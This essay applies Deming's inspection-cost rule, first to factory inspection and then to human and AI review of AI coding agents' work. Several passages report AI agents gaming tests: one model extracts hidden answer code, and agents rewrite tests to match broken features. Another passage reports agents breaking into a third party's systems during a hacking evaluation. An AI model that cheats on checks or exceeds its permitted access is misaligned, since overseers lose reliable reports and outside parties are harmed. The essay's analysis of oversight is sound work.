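Deming did not tell every firm to stop inspecting regardless of its defect rate. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), he listed inadequate testing of incoming materials among the faults that management has to correct. He also mocked a company that had "reduced" its defects by getting rid of eight out of ten inspectors; he wrote that this works "until the defectives start coming back with claims attached."

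In *Out of the Crisis*, he gave a rule for deciding when inspection is worth its cost. Let p be the share of items that are defective, k1 the cost of inspecting one item and k2 the cost of one escaped defect. A firm that inspects nothing pays k2 for every defective item, or p × k2 per item on average. A firm that inspects everything pays k1 per item, and no defects escape. It also has to replace the defective items, but it would have to do that under either policy, so this cost cancels out. Inspecting everything is therefore cheaper when:

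k1 < p × k2, or p > k1 / k2

If an inspection costs $2 and an escaped defect costs $100, the threshold is 2%.

| Defect rate | Cost per item of inspecting nothing | Cost per item of inspecting everything | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $2 | Inspect nothing |
| 4% | $4 | $2 | Inspect everything |

Inspecting only some of the items is never the cheapest policy in this calculation. At a defect rate of 4%, a firm that inspects half the items pays $3 per item, halfway between the cost of inspecting all of them and the cost of inspecting none. If every item is equally likely to be defective, an inspection that is worth its cost for one item is worth it for all of them.

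Under this rule, the order of the changes also matters. A firm with a 4% defect rate should inspect everything, at $2 per item. If it improves the process until the rate is 1%, it can stop inspecting and its cost falls to $1, so the improvement is worth paying for if it costs less than $1 per item. If the firm dismisses the inspectors first, its cost rises to $4 and stays there until the process improves.

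SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) reproduces two examples from Deming's book in which the rule leads to opposite decisions. A television manufacturer was testing every integrated circuit it bought, at $0.30 each. Repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing was worthwhile only if more than 1% of the circuits were defective. Only 0.015% were, so the company was wasting almost $0.30 per circuit, or nearly $18 per 60-circuit set. In the other example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later. The threshold was 0.05%, so the store should have checked every transaction, even though only 0.1% contained mistakes.

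The circuits may have been that good because their manufacturer had tested them. About half of Analog's chips still failed in 1990, but only 50 in a million of the chips its customers received were defective. If the television company's costs applied to these chips, Analog should have tested every one, and its customers should have relied on the testing Analog paid for instead of paying to test the chips again.

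### What the rule assumes

In Deming's version, the firm tests the finished product before shipping it, and k2 is the cost of taking apart and repairing a product that fails this test. "Inspecting nothing" therefore means skipping one check when another is still to come. A firm that drops its last check has to include the customer's losses in k2, and these can be far larger than the cost of repair. Garvin told Flower that the cost of a mistake rises by a factor of ten at each later stage. This is a rule of thumb, but if it held here, a defect that cost $100 inside the factory would cost $1,000 once it reached the customer. The threshold would fall from 2% to 0.2%, and even the process with 1% defects would need full inspection.

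Often nobody knows k2 that precisely. Deming wrote in 1975 that nobody can put a dollar value on a customer's unhappiness over a defective item. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts the rule's logic but says that the cost of an escaped defect is mainly damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. A manager can still use the rule by calculating the break-even cost of an escaped defect. If inspecting an item costs $2 and 1% of items are defective, inspection is worthwhile when an escaped defect costs more than $200. It may be easier to judge whether the true cost is above or below $200 than to estimate it exactly.

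The cost of inspection can change too. For parts that are almost never defective, Baudin prefers gauges and mistake-proofing devices built into the production process, which check every part without adding labour. If such a device lowers the cost from $2 to $0.02 per item, the threshold defect rate falls from 2% to 0.02%, and full inspection becomes worthwhile for many more processes.

The calculation also requires a stable process with a known defect rate. SPC for Excel points out that even a firm that stops full inspection has to check enough items to know that the process is still in statistical control. Emmanuel Papadakis, a supervisor of inspection technology, wrote in 1985 that a critical assumption is that control charts monitor the process continuously and that no batch comes from a period when it was out of control. He applied the rule to several manufacturing cases and found that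 full inspection had saved money where the rule called for it. The aim was to improve each process until inspection could stop, but in several cases the process had still not improved enough after a long time, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

When a process is unstable, last month's defect rate is a poor guide to next month's. Deming wrote that a manufacturer in this position cannot rationally predict its product or its costs. He advised first bringing the main operations, including inspection itself, under statistical control, and only then working on the causes of the remaining defects. Until then, the firm still has to decide what to do with each delivery. Baudin advises inspecting every unit of new items, and every unit from suppliers the firm doesn't trust, until the situation improves.

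Sampling can be useful here, although it isn't in a stable process. Suppose half of the deliveries have no defects, 6% of the items in the other half are defective, and the costs are still $2 and $100. Inspecting nothing costs $3 per item on average, and inspecting everything costs $2. If a small sample from each delivery could reliably show which ones were bad, the firm could inspect only those and pay about $1 per item plus the cost of the samples.

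Inspecting a sample of parts does very little when the supplier is stable and excellent. Baudin considers a supplier that has delivered a million parts, of which three were defective, and now sends 1,000 a day. Each day's delivery has a 99.6% chance of containing no defects. To raise this to 99.8%, the buyer would have to inspect 510 of the 1,000 parts.

### When inspectors miss defects

Deming's rule assumes that inspection finds every defect. He knew that it often doesn't, and wrote in 1975 that inspection results were too often unreliable. His formula doesn't allow for this, but a small extension, which is not Deming's, does. Suppose an inspection catches only a share d of the defective items. The firm then pays k1 for each inspection and still pays k2 for the defects that get through, so its cost per item is k1 + p × (1 − d) × k2. This is less than p × k2, the cost of inspecting nothing,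 when:

p × d × k2 > k1

Suppose 4% of items are defective, inspecting an item costs $2, and each defect that escapes costs $100. Without inspection, the firm pays an average of $4 per item. Perfect inspection would reduce that to $2, and inspectors who catch 80% of defects would reduce it to $2.80. If they catch only 40%, the firm pays $4.40 and would do better to stop inspecting or find a better method. At that catch rate, inspection saves money only when more than 5% of items are defective, compared with 2% for perfect inspection. Poor inspection therefore strengthens the case against inspecting, but escaped defects still cost the firm $4 per item after it stops.

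If the inspectors also reject 3% of the good items and retesting each of these costs $20, false alarms add about $0.58 to the cost per item. In the example where inspectors catch 80% of defects, inspection would still be worthwhile, but by a smaller margin.

A firm can apply the extended rule without knowing p or d, because p × d is the share of inspected items in which the inspectors find a real defect. If they find 16 in every 1,000 items, inspection costs $2,000 and prevents $1,600 of losses, so it isn't worthwhile just to sort out defective items. It might still be worth its cost if the 16 defects help engineers find a cause they can remove, a benefit neither formula includes.

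The inspectors' results can't show how many defects they missed. If they found 16, they may have caught every defect, or there may have been 40 and they caught only 40% of them. To tell the difference, the firm needs a second source of information, such as customer complaints or a few defective items deliberately mixed in with the rest.

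## Applying the doctrine to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as code editors, browsers and terminals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. People can't read code as fast as AI writes it, and in 2026 some programmers argued that they shouldn't try to, for reasons Deming had already given.

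Nearly all the evidence comes from programming. An agent or a person usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before anyone merges it into the shared program. A team that reviews every pull request is practising mass inspection.

### The argument for fewer reviews

Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the software company Tailscale, made this argument in a blog post, *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (apenwarr, 2026). His rule of thumb is that each layer of approval makes a process take ten times as long, and that nearly all of that time is spent waiting. A programmer who fixes a simple bug in 30 minutes waits about five hours for a colleague's review. If an agent writes the fix in 3 minutes, the team saves 27 minutes out of more than five hours. Pennarun gives no data for the factor of ten and knows of no theory behind it, but his point would hold even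 if the factor were much smaller.

Extra reviewers may also catch fewer defects than expected. If two checks each catch 90% of defects independently, only 1% get past both. Pennarun, like Baudin, expects people to try less hard when they know somebody else is checking too. In the worst case, the second check misses everything the first missed, and 10% get through. An AI reviewer has no reason to try less hard, but two reviewers built on similar models may miss the same defects.

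Pennarun wants reviewers to make their own comments unnecessary. For example, programmers who use the language Go no longer argue about spacing in reviews, because a program formats their code. He says teams that stop reviewing need something to replace the reviews, and he suggests starting with components that small teams can build well enough for others to rely on.

His factory example is less convincing. He says Toyota eliminated its inspection phase and gave every worker a button to stop the line. In Baudin's account, car plants never stopped inspecting, and a worker who stops the line because of a defect has inspected the work. The example supports checking early, while people can still find the cause, but it doesn't show that a firm can do without checks.

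Some software companies go further than Pennarun. StrongDM's instructions to its agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans", which *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes as an extreme position in a disputed area.

A short post, *The fix for AI code review isn't more reviewers*, argues for prevention on economic grounds, because the work of detecting defects grows with the amount of code, whereas removing a cause of defects helps with every later change. The post recommends that each change come with a statement of its purpose and evidence of what the agent has already verified. This would save reviewers time, though somebody would still have to check that the evidence is true.

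### What review does besides catching defects

Addy Osmani of Google argues in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that review has become more important, and that the hard part of programming is now deciding which code to trust. He also points out that programmers used to learn how their whole system worked by reading each other's changes. They don't learn this if an agent writes the code and nobody reads it.

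Factory inspection offers much less of this benefit, because someone who sorts good chips from bad ones doesn't need to understand how they work. The benefit is well known in software. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites research from 2013 in which reviews spread knowledge within a team and produced alternative solutions. The programmer Kent Beck gives similar reasons in *Party of One for Code Review!*, a post sponsored by a company that sells AI reviews. But Beck also admits to approving changes he had no time to understand, and nobody learns much from such a review.

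A team could also keep its understanding of a system without reading every change to it. In a proposal by Bodkin and colleagues, independent auditors would pick some pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If they couldn't explain a piece, work on it would stop until they could.

Osmani's view is closer to Pennarun's than it first seems. He thinks people can no longer read every line of code, and wants them to concentrate on changes where a mistake would do serious harm. He describes a programmer, Kun Chen, who merges about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans before the agents start, and an automated check examines the results. Chen's method is close to Deming's advice, but he works alone and has no old system to maintain.

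### Whether review is the bottleneck

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
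|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. AI-authored changes also took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge, controlling for author, month and size.

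So human review was a bottleneck, but the company got around it by reviewing less. If it had insisted on the same human attention for every change, output could hardly have doubled without many more reviewers. AI doesn't account for all of the doubling. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its previous level, after adjusting for anything that affected every developer in a given month.

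The effect on quality is more relevant to Deming's argument, because none of the TQM studies covered firms that inspected less. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the days after an AI-authored change. But the company replaced much of the human inspection with automated inspection, so these results don't show what would happen with no inspection at all. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects that nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

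Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers to study the whole path from code to product. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all the tools together, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

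They explain the loss with a model in which each stage needs both the previous stage's output and human effort. The two are poor substitutes, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If a stage depends equally on code and human effort, and the effort stays the same, the standard formula implies that 2.8 times as much code raises the stage's output by 24%. An unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%.

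This shows that something after coding limits output, but not that it is review. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports the researchers' point that developers also have to test and polish a product and find out what customers want. App stores received more new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise. Faster reviews would not help a company whose main problem is a lack of demand for its app.

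### Who can remove the cause

Deming's advice assumes that a firm's management can remove the causes of defects. A manager who uses an AI agent can remove only some of them. The manager can change the instructions, tests, tools and size of each task, or switch to another model, but only the company that trains a model can change how it reasons.

Changing supplier can matter a lot. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined 26,283 merged pull requests and counted how many the projects undid within 90 days. Projects undid the work of OpenAI's Codex at about half the human rate and that of Devin at about 1.3 times the human rate. Three other agents did not differ clearly from people. Developers may have given the agents different kinds of work, so a manager would have to compare them on the firm's own tasks.

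Better instructions, the most obvious remedy, may help less than one would hope. Many projects keep a file of standing instructions that an agent reads before each task. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment in which such files did not significantly raise the share of tasks that agents completed, but raised costs by over 20%. A good file might still prevent particular mistakes, since an average can combine the effects of useful and harmful instructions.

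A bad instruction can also cause defects in every later task. One instruction file for agents specified a version of the Go language that did not exist yet. Yang, He and Zhou studied 2,870 pull requests that changed such files and found that about 72% got no substantive review. When they had three AI reviewers check some of these changes, the reviewers raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the valid concerns that people had raised. The AI reviewers may have found other problems, which this test would not have counted, but a manager can't rely on them to find the ones people care about. A manager who follows Deming's advice should therefore inspect the instructions more carefully, even while inspecting the code less.

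Tests and tools are a stronger remedy when a program can detect the fault. An automatic formatter removes spacing errors whether a person or an agent wrote the code, but it can't detect that an agent has misunderstood the customer's request. Clearer requests may reduce these misunderstandings, and the rest will remain until there is a better model.

### Whether last month's defect rate still applies

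Deming's cost rule requires a stable process with a known defect rate. Suppose a manager wants to stop reviewing one kind of task once its defect rate is below 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, a run of 300 tasks without a defect would happen only about 5% of the time, so 300 flawless tasks would be reasonable evidence that the rate is lower. A team that does 50 such tasks a month would need six months to reach 300, and someone would have to check every one properly.

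The agent may not stay the same for that long. At the company in He and colleagues' study, developers could have moved through three major model releases between September 2025 and February 2026, and the company also stopped using one of its two coding tools. New models are usually better, but even a model with a lower average defect rate can produce new kinds of defect. Baudin's advice for new parts seems right here, so the firm should inspect everything from a new model until the model has a track record, then inspect less. The firm can build that record faster by running each new model on the same set of old tasks, provided they resemble its current work.

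Agents' tasks also vary much more than integrated circuits do, but Deming's rule assumes that every item is equally likely to be defective. If one agent corrects spelling and redesigns a database, a single defect rate is useless, so the manager should apply the rule to each kind of task separately. This is the best argument for reviewing only some of an agent's work.

### What a passed test proves

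Unlike a faulty chip, an agent that can see or guess how a test works may adapt to it and pass without doing the task. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids as cheating. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

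The cheating made the results almost impossible to interpret. METR measures a model by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. A manager who looked only at passed tests would have seen the higher figure, but METR considers neither reliable.

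In the cost rule, such a fault has a catch rate close to zero, because the work is wrong in a way the test can't detect. Running the same test again won't help. A manager can still act before the agent starts work, since METR thinks that prompts and the exact wording of a task influence how often models cheat. Osmani warns of a related problem where an agent breaks a feature and then rewrites the test to match. He advises reviewers to read changes to tests more carefully than changes to code. Keeping the important tests where the agent can't edit them would be simpler still.

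Tests can also be wrong when nobody exploits them. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of programming tasks, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the task didn't mention, so they rejected correct work. Others checked too little, so incomplete work could pass. Experienced engineers judged this second fault to be the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and OpenAI's partly automated audit found it in 4.1%.

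OpenAI has an interest in blaming failures on the tests, because its own models take them. But it also reported faults that make models look better than they are, and withdrew its own recommendation to use the benchmark. Programmers originally wrote many of the tests to check a single change to an open-source project, and companies write many of their own tests the same way. A manager who sees an agent fail 30% of its tests has to investigate to know whether to fix the agent's instructions or the tests. Deming made a similar point when he told firms to bring inspection itself under statistical control.

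### How expensive the worst mistake could be

Under the extended cost rule, a check is worthwhile when the losses it prevents exceed its cost. The figures in this example are invented. A human review costs $50 and catches half of all defects. An ordinary escaped defect costs $1,000, and a rare action, such as deleting a customer database, costs $5 million.

| | Ordinary defect | Rare, very expensive action |
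|---|---|---|
| Cost if it escapes | $1,000 | $5,000,000 |
| How often it happens | 4% of tasks | 1 in 10,000 tasks |
| Average loss per task without review | $40 | $500 |
| Average loss that review prevents | $20 | $250 |
| Cost of review | $50 | $50 |
| Rate above which review is worthwhile | 10% | 1 in 50,000 |

At a defect rate of 4%, the manager should stop reviewing for ordinary defects and spend the money on prevention. But the same review is worth five times its cost when it covers the expensive action.

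Other costs and benefits change these thresholds. If waiting for the review costs another $50, as Pennarun's argument suggests it could, the threshold for ordinary defects doubles from 10% to 20%. If the team instead learns something worth $20 from each review, the threshold falls from 10% to 6%. Delay should matter less than it used to, because an agent draws no salary while it waits and can start other work.

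A manager can almost never show that the rare action is rare enough to ignore. The manager would need about 150,000 tasks without an incident to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 in 50,000, and by then the firm would probably have changed models several times.

Agents have already caused losses outside the firm that ran them. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in July. Reviewing the agents' finished work would have been too late to prevent this. When an action takes effect immediately, someone has to check it beforehand.

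Prevention can still help by limiting the loss. If the agent works on a copy of the database, deleting the copy might cost $1,000 instead of the $5 million for deleting the original, and the manager can treat the mistake as an ordinary defect. Limiting the loss is as consistent with Deming's ideas as lowering the defect rate, and it doesn't require access to the model's training.

### Cheap checks that miss a lot

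Much of the case against inspection is that people are slow and expensive, which AI reviewers are not. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude models review 90 agent-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites. All the changes had passed a benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The most expensive model, Opus 5.5, did 270 reviews for $23.30, or about 9 cents each.

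Even in the best setting, the reviewers accepted 45% of the wrong changes. Two of the researchers work for a company that makes software with built-in AI review, so this result goes against their interest. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because for 32 of the 55 changes it is debatable whether the task required what the stricter test checked.

At 9 cents per review, an AI reviewer that catches half of all defects would be worthwhile even if only 1 change in 5,000 contained a $1,000 defect. But across all the models and settings, the reviewers also rejected about 9% of the correct changes. If settling each false alarm takes $50 of a person's time, the cost of an AI review rises to about $4.50 per change, and the review is worthwhile only if at least about 0.9% of changes contain such a defect. That threshold is still less than a tenth of the one for human review.

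A cheap AI review can also make a more expensive human review unnecessary. Shen and colleagues report that the stricter tests reject about 17% of the Django changes that pass the ordinary ones. At the invented costs above, human review of all these changes would be worthwhile. If an AI reviewer first removes 55% of the wrong changes and 9% of the correct ones, about 9% of those left are wrong, just below the 10% threshold for human review. The calculation assumes that people would catch half of the remaining defects, but these may be the hardest to find.

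AI reviewers are improving quickly. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, tested them on 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each with a known bug. The best reviewer mentioned the bug in its first five comments 72% of the time, compared with 48% for the best model five months earlier. It found 64% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging the change, so it could have caught many that human reviewers missed. These figures are better than those for Django partly because it is easier to mention a bug than to reject a change over it.

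The same reviewers did up to 25.5% worse on a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. They also did worse on large and varied changes. A firm should therefore measure the share of bugs that AI reviewers catch in its own code, for example by testing them on old changes that turned out to contain bugs.

Different AI reviewers could make up for each other's gaps. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four of them on 146 pull requests and found that 93% of the flagged places were flagged by only one reviewer. The small overlap suggests that a second reviewer adds a lot, but the overlap would be just as small if many of the flags were wrong.

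### Which agent work the doctrine fits

The advice to stop depending on mass inspection fits some of what agents do well and some of it badly.

| Kind of work | What decides it | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| A prototype that nobody relies on | Defects cost very little | Rarely worthwhile |
| Frequent, similar tasks with a sound automatic test | The manager can remove recurring causes and undo mistakes | Review everything at first, then only samples |
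| New features in a large, old program | Defects vary and often depend on the rest of the program | Review the large or risky changes |
| Payments, access rights and deleting data | One mistake can cost more than thousands of reviews | Review before the action takes effect |
| The agents' own instructions and tests | A mistake affects all later work | Review every change |

The doctrine fits the second row best. For example, a firm might use an agent to convert thousands of old customer records to a new format. An automatic test can compare each new record with the old one, and the firm can keep the originals. If 3% of the records have the wrong date, the manager can find out which date format the agent mishandled and correct the instructions. Having people read every record would cost far more and would not fix the cause.

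A prototype also needs little review, because defects cost little before a program has users. The manager has to notice when it stops being a prototype. Osmani warns that teams often keep their early habits for months after a program has gained users. Each escaped defect then costs more, so a review that would have wasted money on the prototype may become necessary, even if the agent has become more reliable.

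Many tasks outside programming have no automatic test. Suppose an agent writes market reports, and the only way to find a wrong figure is to repeat part of the research. Checking every report might take almost as much work as writing it, so prevention is attractive, but the manager needs some checks to learn which errors to prevent. It would make sense to check a few reports thoroughly, sort the errors by type as the Indian mills did with cloth defects, and use them to improve the agent's instructions or sources. A quick look at every report would probably take as much work and reveal less about the causes.
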